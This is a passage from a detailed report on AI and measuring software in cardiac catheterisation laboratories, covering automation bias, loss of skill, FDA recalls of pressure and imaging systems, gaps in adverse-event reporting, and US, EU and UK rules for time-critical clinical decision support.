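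The published percentages imply that 89 of the 129 respondents had received no training in AI. Of these, 19.1% described themselves as well acquainted with AI, compared with 76.5% of those who had been trained more than once. People who felt more familiar with AI also trusted it more. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and the survey did not test whether they could recognise a bad result from AI. Training that raises trust without teaching where the software fails could make automation bias worse.

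McAuliffe (2026), a cardiology fellow in the United States, writes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Cath Lab* that fellowships include no formal teaching on how to validate an algorithm or recognise bias in its training data. He says cardiologists learn instead from conferences, journals, companies and the products themselves. He gives no data, but his observation is consistent with the lack of training reported in the Italian survey.

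### Whether relying on software erodes skill

In the Italian survey, 62.0% of respondents agreed that AI may encourage excessive reliance on its recommendations. The survey measured opinion and did not test the stronger claim that people who rely on software gradually lose the ability to work without it.

Reliance on software and loss of skill need different evidence. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment might have read as well as before without the software. To show that skill has declined, researchers would need to test the same clinicians without software, both before they adopt it and after months of use, preferably alongside colleagues who never used it. None of the coronary studies described here did this. The FFR cohort studies recorded treatment, and Li and colleagues tested how participants responded to new information, not whether their unaided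 judgement changed.

The risk of losing a skill also depends on which skill it is. Cardiologists are not very good at judging flow from a film, as the conflicts with FFR and computed ratios show, so losing this skill may do little harm. Losing the ability to read an ECG would be more serious, because cardiologists can recognise many of the heart attacks that Queen of Hearts misses, and this is a hospital's main protection against the algorithm's errors.

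Emergency procedures give operators few chances to practise a skill. If software proposes the stent size in every primary PCI, an operator who performs the US minimum of 11 a year may go the whole year without sizing a stent unaided in an emergency, and then have to do so when the system fails. Planned procedures provide more practice, but only if the operator estimates the size before seeing the software's proposal.

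Trainees might never acquire the skill, which a before-and-after study of experienced operators would miss. Software could also help them learn, and 74.4% of respondents to the Italian survey thought that AI could support the training of younger colleagues. A trainee who estimates a stent's diameter before seeing the measurement gets an immediate correction, while one who sees the measurement first gets the right size for that patient but little practice in judging the size for the next one.

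## Incident reports and recalls

A limited search found no public report of a patient being harmed because a catheterisation team followed wrong advice from AI. The search consisted of a few web and PubMed queries that named FFRangio, HeartFlow (which estimates FFR from a CT scan) and Merge Hemo (which records pressures during catheterisation). It did not include a direct query of MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It also did not cover court records, regulators outside the United States, or AI that reads ECGs or OCT images, and case reports and news archives were not searched systematically. The search could have missed cases in any of these areas, so it is only weak evidence that none exist.

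The search found a wrong HeartFlow result in a patient who later needed urgent catheterisation, and several recalls of measuring systems that catheterisation laboratories use. In the United States, a recall is the correction or removal of a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces. Many recalls involve only a software update or new instructions, and hospitals keep using the device. The FDA does not attribute any of the faults in these measuring systems to AI, but the faults show how an operator ends up with a wrong number or none.

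### A false negative before an urgent catheterisation

Heartflow describes its product as AI-based software that builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries from a CT scan and uses the model to compute a pressure ratio. Doctors use the result to help decide whether a patient with suspected coronary disease needs further investigation.

In January 2019, a patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis. The patient later developed serious chest pain and had a CT scan, which led doctors to recognise the earlier result as a false negative and refer the patient urgently for catheterisation. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the case from its entry in MAUDE, where it is classified as an injury. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not the software.

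This case is the closest to the harm in question, but the wrong advice came before the patient reached the laboratory, and the catheterisation was part of the remedy. The published account does not establish whether a correct result would have led to earlier treatment or prevented the chest pain.

Babic and colleagues think "injury" is the wrong label because the device did not cause the harm, but that is debatable. A doctor who receives a negative result cannot tell whether the software or an analyst produced the error. If the analyst's job was to correct the software's model of the arteries, the analyst may have missed a software error, which would be a form of automation bias inside the company. HeartFlow's explanation, as Babic and colleagues report it, does not rule this out. US rules also list user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, so the company had reason to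 report the case even if the software worked as designed.

### Pressures that disagree between systems

The computer that reads a pressure wire may receive the aortic pressure from a separate haemodynamic system, which records pressures and heart rhythm throughout the procedure. The two systems sometimes come from different manufacturers, and errors can arise where they connect.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Volcano V2.5 FFR/IFR software* (2019) covers 3,667 units in which the aortic pressure could be misaligned when hospitals connected the software to haemodynamic systems from McKesson or Schwarzer, or to some of Philips's own. Volcano wrote to customers in late 2018 to explain how to detect the problem, and planned to send engineers to install an update. In April 2020 customers received a second notice with instructions to call technical support if the aortic pressure was off by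 more than 3 mmHg. The FDA closed the recall in July 2022. It gives the cause as "employee error" and does not report whether any patient was harmed.

An error of 3 mmHg can be enough to change the advice. Suppose that the pressure beyond a narrowing is 73 mmHg and the true aortic pressure is 90:

73 / 90 = 0.81

The cardiologist would usually leave this artery alone. If the system reads the aortic pressure as 93, the ratio falls below the cut-off and favours treatment:

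73 / 93 = 0.78

An operator who repeated the division would get 0.78 again, because the error is in the input pressure. The error is exactly 3 mmHg, so it would not have met the threshold in the 2020 notice, which was more than 3 mmHg.

With a true aortic pressure of 90 mmHg, an overestimate of 3 mmHg reverses the advice for true ratios from just above 0.80 to about 0.83. The range widens as blood pressure falls. If the true distal pressure is 50 mmHg and the true aortic pressure is 60 mmHg, the true ratio is 0.83, but an aortic reading of 63 mmHg gives 0.79. A fixed error therefore matters more when a patient's circulation is failing, although a cardiologist would seldom base a decision on FFR in that situation.

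The example assumes that the error affects only the aortic pressure. Before crossing a narrowing, the team normally places the wire's sensor at the tip of the guide catheter and adjusts the wire to match the aortic reading. If the aortic pressure is already 3 mmHg too high, this adjustment adds 3 mmHg to the wire's reading as well, so most of the error cancels out and the ratio becomes 76 / 93, or 0.82. The error distorts the ratio as much as in the example only if it appears after this step or the team skips the step. It is unclear from the FDA's entry when the misalignment arose, so the number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from none to a great many.

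A tolerance of 3 mmHg also has some justification, because small differences between two pressure systems are hard to avoid and change the advice only near the cut-off, where errors do the least harm. A misalignment of 10 mmHg would have been more serious, turning a true ratio of 0.88 into 0.79 (79 / 100) at the same aortic pressure. The public entry does not give the size of the largest error.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips Interventional Hemodynamic Application* (2024) covers 391 units in which the pressure waves from two devices might be out of sync. Philips told hospitals to follow its instructions for connecting the pressure wire and, if they saw the problem, to repeat normalisation, the step that matches the two readings. The company also planned to visit each site to install a software update. The FDA attributes the fault to the design or selection of a component and again does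 not mention actual harm.

A small delay should hardly change FFR, because FFR compares pressures averaged over whole heartbeats. The delay matters more for a resting ratio such as iFR, which uses only the part of each heartbeat when the heart is relaxed. If the aortic pressure is 80 and the distal pressure is 70 during this part, the ratio is 0.88. If the distal wave arrives late, the system may pair the same aortic reading with a distal pressure of 74 from a moment earlier, which gives a ratio of 0.93. The usual cut-off for iFR is 0.89, so the delay would change the result from treatment to no treatment. This example is simplified, since iFR averages many readings, but it shows how two accurate pressures can produce a wrong ratio.

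These faults are relevant to AI because its advice depends on similar inputs. For example, a wrong aortic pressure from the haemodynamic system could enter FFRangio's calculation even if the software worked perfectly.

### Measurements assigned to the wrong place

SyncVision links measurements from inside the artery to positions on the angiogram, a process called co-registration. The operator slowly pulls the pressure wire back through the artery, and the screen shows the pressure ratio at each point. A sudden change marks a narrowing worth treating, while a gradual one suggests disease along the whole vessel.

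FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall The SyncVision System* (2022) covered 3,216 units. In some software combinations, measuring fractional flow reserve (FFR) earlier in the same session could make the co-registered values wrong. The value at the far end of the artery would be too high, so a diseased artery could look healthier than it was. According to the recall notice, users could rely on the incorrect measurements and give inappropriate treatment.

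The system did display a warning, "Insufficient data, distal segment is not co-registered". An operator could take this to mean that part of the artery was missing from the display, without realising that the values on the screen might be wrong. The earlier FFR measurement is a better clue if it came from the same artery, because an operator who had just measured 0.76 would have reason to question a co-registered value of 0.84.

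Philips gave hospitals three ways to avoid the problem. Just before the pullback, the user could take a single iFR measurement, return to the case menu and re-enter the live screen, or leave the procedure and reopen it. Philips also planned to add these instructions to the manual. None of the workarounds takes long, but each depends on someone remembering that an earlier measurement has made a later one unreliable. A nurse helping out from another unit at three in the morning may find that hard to remember. The FDA lists the cause as device design, and its entry mentions no patient injuries.

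FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Gentuity HFOCT Imaging System* (2026) reports Gentuity's finding that some recordings could contain repeated frames. Operators use the distance between OCT cross-sections to measure how long a narrowing is, so repeated frames would distort that length. The recall began in March 2026 and covers 184 units, 28 in the United States and the rest in Belgium and Japan.

Suppose a system records a frame every 0.2 millimetres, so a diseased segment 24 millimetres long fills 120 frames. If the recording of that segment contained 15 extra copies, the segment would fill 135 frames and appear to be 27 millimetres long, and the operator might choose a longer stent than necessary. If the copies instead replaced frames that the system failed to record, the total length would be right but part of the artery would be missing from the images. The FDA's entry does not specify which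 of these happened.

Gentuity told hospitals that it would install new software within six months and that, until then, they should follow a revised manual to correct for repeated frames. The operator therefore has to find the duplicates and allow for them during the procedure. The recall entry lists version 23.2.13 under the product but versions 21.11 to 23.3.13 under the reason for the recall, which could confuse a hospital trying to find out whether its console is affected. The entry does not mention any actual harm.

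### Merge Hemo's wrong ratios and blank screen

Merge Hemo is a haemodynamic system that can calculate FFR itself. It uses pressures from other companies' wires, according to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device filings. The user can move markers on a touchscreen to choose which part of the recording to include.

In April 2016, Merge Healthcare began recalling software that could show a wrong FFR value while the team was recording. The recall covered 24 sites, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1778-2017*, a third-party copy of the FDA's entry. The copy does not describe the size or direction of the error, the remedy or any harm to patients. If the displayed pressures were right and only the ratio was wrong, an operator could have caught the error by dividing one pressure by the other.

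A recall that began a month earlier involved an error that was harder to catch. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2707-2017*, another copy of an FDA entry, the part of Merge Hemo that collects the patient's signals could send out a pressure that did not match the original waveform. Equipment that used this output to calculate FFR would start from a wrong pressure, as in the Volcano recall.

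Merge Hemo's study report could also show an INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, that differed from the result imported from the hospital's laboratory. The team uses this number to judge the risk of bleeding. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge HEMO software* (2016) dates the recall to July 2012, when the company emailed customers about an upgrade, but the FDA did not post the entry in its public database until August 2016, four years later.

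A missing number can put a patient at risk, even though it is easier to notice than a wrong one. In February 2016, a Merge Hemo screen went black during a catheterisation. Healthcare Dive reported that antivirus software was running hourly scans on the computer, and that the team waited about five minutes for the system to restart while the patient was sedated. They then completed the procedure. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, the patient was not harmed.

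The hospital had reportedly not followed the instructions for installing the antivirus software. IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* attributes this finding to an FDA investigation, but Becker's Hospital Review attributes it to an event report filed by Merge. The source matters because Merge had an interest in blaming the hospital. Merge's instructions did tell hospitals to exclude medical images and patient data from antivirus scans, so the explanation may well be correct.

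The outcome of the 2016 blackout depended partly on when the scan happened to start. Losing the screen for five minutes is an inconvenience if the patient is stable, but five minutes is far too long if blood pressure is falling and the team needs the pressure trace to find the cause.

Other recalls of the system also involved missing information. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo software* (2017) lists 242 sites where the monitor might fail to communicate with the computer after the team switched it on. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo* (2025) covers 84 units in which the blood pressure cuff could stop working and display an error message if staff set it to start at a very high pressure. Merge told hospitals to keep another means of measuring blood pressure at hand and offered to replace faulty parts. This backup plan is workable when a reading is missing, because the team knows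 it needs to get one another way.

| System | What reaches the operator | What might reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano FFR software | A plausible ratio based on a wrong aortic pressure | The aortic pressure on the haemodynamic system's own screen |
| SyncVision | Ratios that are too high at the far end of the artery | The on-screen warning, or an earlier FFR measurement in the same artery |
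| Philips haemodynamic software | Two pressure waves out of step | The timing of the waves on the screen |
| Gentuity OCT | A wrong length | Identical neighbouring frames, or a length measured on the angiogram |
| Merge Hemo, FFR display | A wrong ratio | Dividing the two pressures by hand |
| Merge Hemo, blackout | No information | The black screen |

The SyncVision warning comes from the FDA's entry, and the other checks are inferences from how each fault worked. Almost all of them compare the suspect number with another measurement already available in the room. A cardiologist who uses angiography-derived FFR instead of a pressure wire lacks the most useful comparison.

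All the recalls described here are Class II. RecallCheck explains that the FDA uses this class when a fault may cause temporary or reversible harm, or when serious harm is unlikely. The class describes possible harm and does not count injuries. The number of units recalled also doesn't show how often the faults occurred, because one console may serve hundreds of patients a year, many of whom will never need the affected measurement.

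### Recalls of AI devices

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a JAMA Health Forum analysis of recalls across all 950 devices that the FDA listed as using AI and had authorised through November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls between them, an average of three each. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

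Tinglong Dai, the lead author, told Healthcare Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. But the FDA does not require trials for most AI devices, so many devices that have not been recalled must lack them too. To show that trials prevent recalls, researchers would have to compare recall rates for devices with and without trials.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies. The true ratio probably lies between 0.84 and 3.52 (95% credible interval).

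Ren and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is associated with more recalls, but their interval is also compatible with fewer recalls, so it does not justify much confidence in this conclusion. It is just as unclear how much incorrect use contributes. Devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.33 times the hazard of recall, but the interval was 0.97 to 10.71. The study included only 43 recalled devices, too few for precise estimates.

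*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues) examined the causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices and compared these recalls with those of other devices that the FDA had cleared by the same route.

| Cause of recall | AI devices | Software-related devices | All devices cleared by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
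| All software causes | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Software design alone | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 23% | 6% | 9% |

As expected, software causes a larger share of recalls for AI devices than for devices in general, since many other devices contain little or no software. The comparison with software-related devices is fairer, and it shows only a modest difference. It is more worrying that nearly one recall in four was still under investigation, with its cause unknown.

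The categories limit what can be learned about AI from these figures. Chen and colleagues list 42 causes, including labelling mix-ups, packaging and storage, but none for unsuitable training data or a network that performs badly in certain patients. If Queen of Hearts were recalled for missing heart attacks in people with left bundle branch block, the FDA would probably have to enter the cause as "software design", a label that could also apply to a frozen screen.

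The FDA's list also includes whole scanners and monitors that contain some AI. Recalls of devices on the list have involved noisy scanning, a faulty locking mechanism and grease that showed up on images of the head. A figure such as 60 devices out of 950 therefore does not measure how often AI gives wrong advice. It could be too high because it includes unrelated faults, or too low because a company may correct its software without calling the update a recall. The American Hospital Association notes that the JAMA Health Forum analysis excluded those updates.

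### What reports to MAUDE contain

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. These reports go into the FDA's MAUDE database, along with voluntary reports from clinicians and patients.

Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 36 (5.2%) had a report in the adverse event database. Those 36 devices accounted for 489 reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have been safe, little used or poorly monitored, and the database does not show which.

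Babic and colleagues used a different method and linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of these reports and a glucose meter that patients use at home for 275, together 63% of the total. In their table, the four product codes with the most reports make up only 82%, which does not support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

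HeartFlow's product code came third, with 94 malfunctions, seven injuries and no deaths. HeartFlow may have had more users than coronary software with no reports, or the company may have reported more conscientiously, so these counts do not show that its software is more dangerous. The company reported the 2019 false negative even though it did not blame its software, which suggests some willingness to report.

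The reports often lack the details that an investigator would need to find out whether AI played a part.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

If a report from a catheterisation laboratory omits the location, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator was using the software at the table or a colleague was running it in the control room. Without a date, the investigator will struggle to establish which version was installed. Even a complete report may not contain the film, the outline the software traced or the value the operator saw, and without these nobody can determine whether the advice was wrong.

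The labels can also mislead. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' data involved users of the glucose meter, but nothing in the reports indicated that the meter was responsible. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, both labelled as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Someone counting only deaths would focus on the glucose meter and overlook the failed alerts.

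*AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, from Macquarie University in Australia, analyses accounts of 266 safety events involving AI from six years of MAUDE reports. In 82% of the events, the problem was in acquiring the data the AI needed, while 11% involved the device, including its algorithm. Forty-three events (about 16%) harmed a patient. Problems with how people used the device made up a larger share of the harmful events than of the others.

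These percentages cover only the problems that people noticed and reported, so they do not show that algorithms cause only a small part of the harm. A poor scan or a missing image is easier to notice than an algorithm's misjudgement of a good image. The large share of data problems is still consistent with the recalls of pressure systems, where the error also arose before the final calculation.

### Why wrong advice goes unreported

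Suppose software estimates a ratio of 0.83 for a narrowing when a pressure wire would have measured 0.76. The cardiologist leaves the artery untreated and the patient goes home. Eight months later, the narrowing causes a heart attack and the patient goes to a different hospital. Probably no one would report the software's error.

Nobody saw a malfunction during the original procedure. The software produced a number in the normal range, on time and without an error message. By comparison, MAUDE held 486 usable reports about three pressure wires from January 2010 to April 2020. The most common faults were a broken tip (174 reports), a kinked wire (152), lost communication (141) and a broken shaft (67). An operator notices any of these almost at once, and a broken tip inside a patient's artery has to be explained.

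The wrong ratio may not even count as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction allowed for a 20% chance of that outcome. If the software gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be faulty, but a report on any one patient could not show this. Similarly, a company that advertises a sensitivity of 92% has disclosed that its algorithm will miss some blocked arteries. A hospital that reports a missed blockage may be told that the product performed as specified.

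The cardiologist makes the final decision, and the medical notes record it as theirs. A cardiologist who suspects the software's advice was wrong may be reluctant to file a report that also documents their own failure to question it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists more ordinary obstacles to reporting. Staff may not recognise that a device was involved, may not know how to report a problem, or may work in a hospital where people seldom report anything.

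The connection is even harder to see by the time of the heart attack. About 7% of patients in both groups of ALL-RISE had an event within a year, so a heart attack after eight months would not seem unusual to cardiologists at the second hospital. They might assume that the narrowing had worsened since the first procedure, and they could be right. Without a wire reading from the original day, they cannot tell whether the ratio was wrong or was correct and the disease then progressed.

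An unnecessary stent is even less likely to lead to a report. If the software gives 0.77 when a pressure wire would have read 0.84, the cardiologist stents the narrowing, the final film looks good and the patient is grateful. A complication months later would probably count as a known risk of stents.

Errors of under-reliance similarly go unreported. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors find unhelpful and ignore. If a doctor dismisses a correct STEMI alert, the hospital may investigate the delay as a clinical error, but it has no device malfunction to report to the FDA.

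A rough calculation suggests the scale of under-reporting. At the accuracy found in FAST-FFR, FFRangio would misclassify about 800 of every 10,000 narrowings. Most of these errors would do little or no harm, but 800 is close to the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues found for all AI devices over 14 years. If even a tenth of the wrong results from one widely used product were reported, MAUDE would contain far more reports about AI devices than it does.

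Even if clinicians reported every error they noticed, nobody could calculate an error rate without knowing how many times they had used the software. Ten reports would suggest a serious problem if they came from 1,000 procedures, but might not if they came from a million. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* explains that MAUDE does not contain the number of procedures, so researchers cannot use it to calculate incidence or compare the safety of two products. The database also cannot establish that a device caused an event. Publicity can prompt many reports about one product while problems with another go unreported.

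The lack of a denominator also weakens comparisons over time. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a news investigation, describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. A rise in reports after 2021 could mean that the AI made the system less safe, but it could also reflect more operations, more years on the market or more attention to AI devices. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version and what went wrong in them.

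## Rules and safeguards for time-critical advice

Because so few errors lead to a report, most protection against wrong advice has to come before and during the procedure. Regulators decide which software a company may sell and for what purpose, while hospitals decide who uses it, for which decisions and with what checks.

### Regulated devices and exempt software in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Such software does not need FDA clearance. It has to meet four conditions, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, contains FDA's interpretation of each:

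- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood pressure reading or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

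Most of the AI software described so far fails the condition on images and signals. Queen of Hearts analyses ECGs, FFRangio and QFR analyse angiograms, and Ultreon and CA-GPT analyse OCT images. They would count as devices however much time the operator had to consider the result.

FDA's position on urgent advice therefore matters mainly for software that works from text or numbers. One of the agency's examples is a program that uses ST elevation from a written ECG report and enzyme results from the patient's record to identify people who may be having a heart attack. Although the program never analyses the ECG tracing itself, FDA still regulates it because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports a time-critical decision.

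By the same reasoning, a language model sold to advise on treatment during a heart attack would be a device, even if the cardiologist typed in the case. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because FDA's conditions depend on what the software is intended to do, and its maker may not intend any medical use. A cardiologist who asks a chatbot about a patient during a procedure may be using a product that no regulator has assessed for that purpose. Desroche, Cook and Modine (2026) know of no language-model system for cardiology that regulators in Europe or the United States have cleared to make decisions by itself (*Co-pilot, Not Autopilot*). Officials from FDA and the MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, were still working on suitable rules for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

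FDA justifies its position by saying that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The experiments described earlier support this only in part, since people in a hurry stayed close to whichever answer came first, their own or the software's. FDA also has a simpler argument that does not depend on those experiments, which is that a clinician without enough time cannot review the basis of a recommendation, however clearly the software presents it.

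### What changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), FDA argued for regulating urgent advice because such advice directs clinicians instead of supporting them and because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its basis. The 2026 revision keeps only the second of these reasons.

| Type of software | September 2022 | January 2026 |
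|---|---|---|
| Advice for a time-critical decision | Device, for both reasons | Device, because there is no time for review |
| A single recommendation, not urgent | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| A risk score, not urgent | Device | The same leniency for some scores |
| Heart attack detection from reported ST changes and enzymes | Device | Device |
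| FFR computed from a CT scan | Device | Device |

The FDA published the revision on 6 January. The National Law Review pointed out that at least one passage still used the old reasoning about urgent decisions. The FDA deleted the leftover wording in a corrected version on 29 January.

The revision makes no practical difference to software for a suspected heart attack. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, also concludes that FDA's overall approach to time-critical software is the same. But FDA's legal argument is now stronger. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reported regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's objection that the 2022 test of urgency went beyond the statute. None of the statute's four conditions mentions time, but one requires that a professional be able to review the basis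 of the advice. FDA now relies on that condition, which supports its argument best because a review takes time.

The change for single recommendations is larger. In 2022, FDA warned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without question than an item from a list. The revised discussion of automation bias omits this warning. However, FDA limits the new leniency to less urgent uses and would not extend it to software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

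Covington notes that FDA still has not defined "time critical". The agency's examples include software that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital admission, which suggests that the term covers more than decisions made within minutes, as in a STEMI. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant does not count as time critical, so it does not lose the leniency. A company whose software advises on a decision due in two or three days would have to guess whether the term applies.

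FDA oversees software classed as a device, but this does not give the operator more time to check the software's output. FDA cleared QFR 3.0 on the basis that a user checks each automated step, and that user may be needed elsewhere during an emergency.

### European and British rules

EU device law places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*. Its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and also needs assessment by a notified body. AI that measures coronary arteries or detects blockages on an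 ECG should meet both conditions.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The better-known date, 2 December 2027, applies to separate uses such as recruitment and education.

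Sources disagree about the length of the delay because they give different original dates. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2027, while the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, gives 2 August 2026. FPF is probably right, because the new regulation's preamble refers to all the Act's rules applying by 2 August 2027. Some products may have more time, since Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the regulation clarifies the scope of a grace period.

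Device law continues to apply in the meantime, and the AI Act already requires hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. A hospital could probably meet the new version with a general course that doesn't mention where the hospital's own software fails.

The high-risk duties may also change before they take effect. An amendment published by artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. A separate reform would make device law the main framework for medical AI. In its position of 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate duties but wanted hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight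 of high-risk devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in this way. The association has a commercial interest in certification, and manufacturers have an interest in less of it.

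The reform would also change the classification of software, which AboutPharma reports would depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences treatment. The FDA considers whether a clinician has time to check the advice, while the EU proposal is based on the potential harm. Both approaches would keep software for a STEMI under outside review. They could differ for non-urgent decisions about serious disease, where there is time to check the advice but an error is still dangerous.

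The UK is moving towards closer monitoring of products after they go on sale. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI have been accepted. One would let regulators authorise certain updates in advance, so that companies need not apply again for each change. Patients could benefit from corrections sooner, but a hospital that had tested one version might end up using another. These proposals concern the continuing review of products and do not resolve how to use them when time is short.

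### The FFRangio label in an emergency

In its statement on what FFRangio is for and how clinicians should use it, Medtronic describes the result as "a supportive aid" and "one of several clinical data points". The others are the angiogram, the patient's history and symptoms, other tests and the judgement of a trained clinician.

Suppose the culprit artery is open and FFRangio gives 0.77 for a narrowing in a second artery. The software calculated this ratio from the same angiogram the operator sees, so if two arteries overlap on the films, both the image and the ratio may be wrong. The history may be limited to what the ambulance crew reported on arrival. The patient's chest pain came from the culprit artery, so it is weak evidence about the second one. A pressure wire would provide new information, although changes in the small vessels could distort its reading at that point. The operator's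 own judgement probably rests largely on the angiogram too.

The operator can therefore formally comply with the instruction, but has few independent facts to weigh against the number. More become available over the next few days, when the patient can explain whether he used to get chest pain on the stairs and the team can measure the narrowing with a wire once the small vessels have recovered. For a stable patient, following the label properly usually means postponing the decision.

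The statement lists no known contraindications (conditions in which clinicians should not use the product). This is not evidence that the product is safe in a STEMI, because FAST-FFR excluded patients with that condition. Medtronic warns that accuracy depends on film quality and refers users to the manual for full instructions.

The label also does not match the best evidence for the product. The reassuring results of ALL-RISE come from a protocol that required operators to follow the number, whereas Medtronic asks clinicians to weigh it against other information. Medtronic's approach may well be safer when the film is poor, but the trial did not test it.

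### Responsibility for following or overriding advice

The label's wording leaves the decision with the clinician. If the operator stents the second artery and the 0.77 value was wrong, the company can point out that it told clinicians to consider other information. If the operator leaves the artery alone and the value was right, the patient's record shows that the operator overrode a warning.

Desroche and colleagues agree that the clinician "remains entirely responsible for the decision", citing the human oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But that requirement does not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it does not by itself release a manufacturer from responsibility for its product. In the SyncVision recall, for example, the FDA attributed the wrong pressure ratios to the device's design. It would be unreasonable to hold an operator entirely responsible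 for failing to detect such a fault during a procedure. The hospital also chose the software, trained the staff and decided how many people would be on call.

Courts may divide responsibility differently depending on the country and the facts. A cardiologist's best protection is probably a brief note explaining why they followed or rejected the advice, and a hospital protocol that allowed them to do either. Without a protocol, a cardiologist who overrides the software has to defend a personal choice against a number that looks objective.

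McAuliffe (2026) argues in *Part 3* that cardiologists have little professional guidance for writing such a protocol. He complains that professional societies have offered little insight and that the field is "largely devoid of regulatory clarity". The second complaint goes too far, since FDA's position on software that analyses images is quite clear, but the meaning of "time critical" is indeed unclear. McAuliffe suggests questions that operators should ask about any tool, including what use FDA cleared it for, whether it continues to learn after installation, and how they would recognise a failure during a live case, which is the hardest to answer from a product brochure.

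### Seven safeguards and their cost

A hospital would meet the following safeguards roughly in this order. The times are estimates for a prepared team.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Time during an emergency | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tool silently on local cases | Lower accuracy in the hospital's own patients | None | Studies show that accuracy varies; the benefit of a silent run is reasoning |
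| List decisions where staff may not use it | Use in untested or unsuitable conditions | None if the software hides the result; otherwise seconds | Trials support some entries; the rest is reasoning |
| Record the operator's own reading first | Copying a wrong answer | 5 to 15 seconds | Experiments, mostly with non-experts |
| Show the contours and frames | A plausible number from a bad tracing | 10 to 20 seconds at the table | Mixed experiments in other fields |
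| Agree what to do on disagreement | Argument or silence under pressure | Seconds, or several minutes for a pressure wire | Trials show that a second artery can often wait; the rest is reasoning |
| Rehearse failure | A blank screen or wrong number that nobody has met before | None | Expert advice on drills; reasoning for AI |
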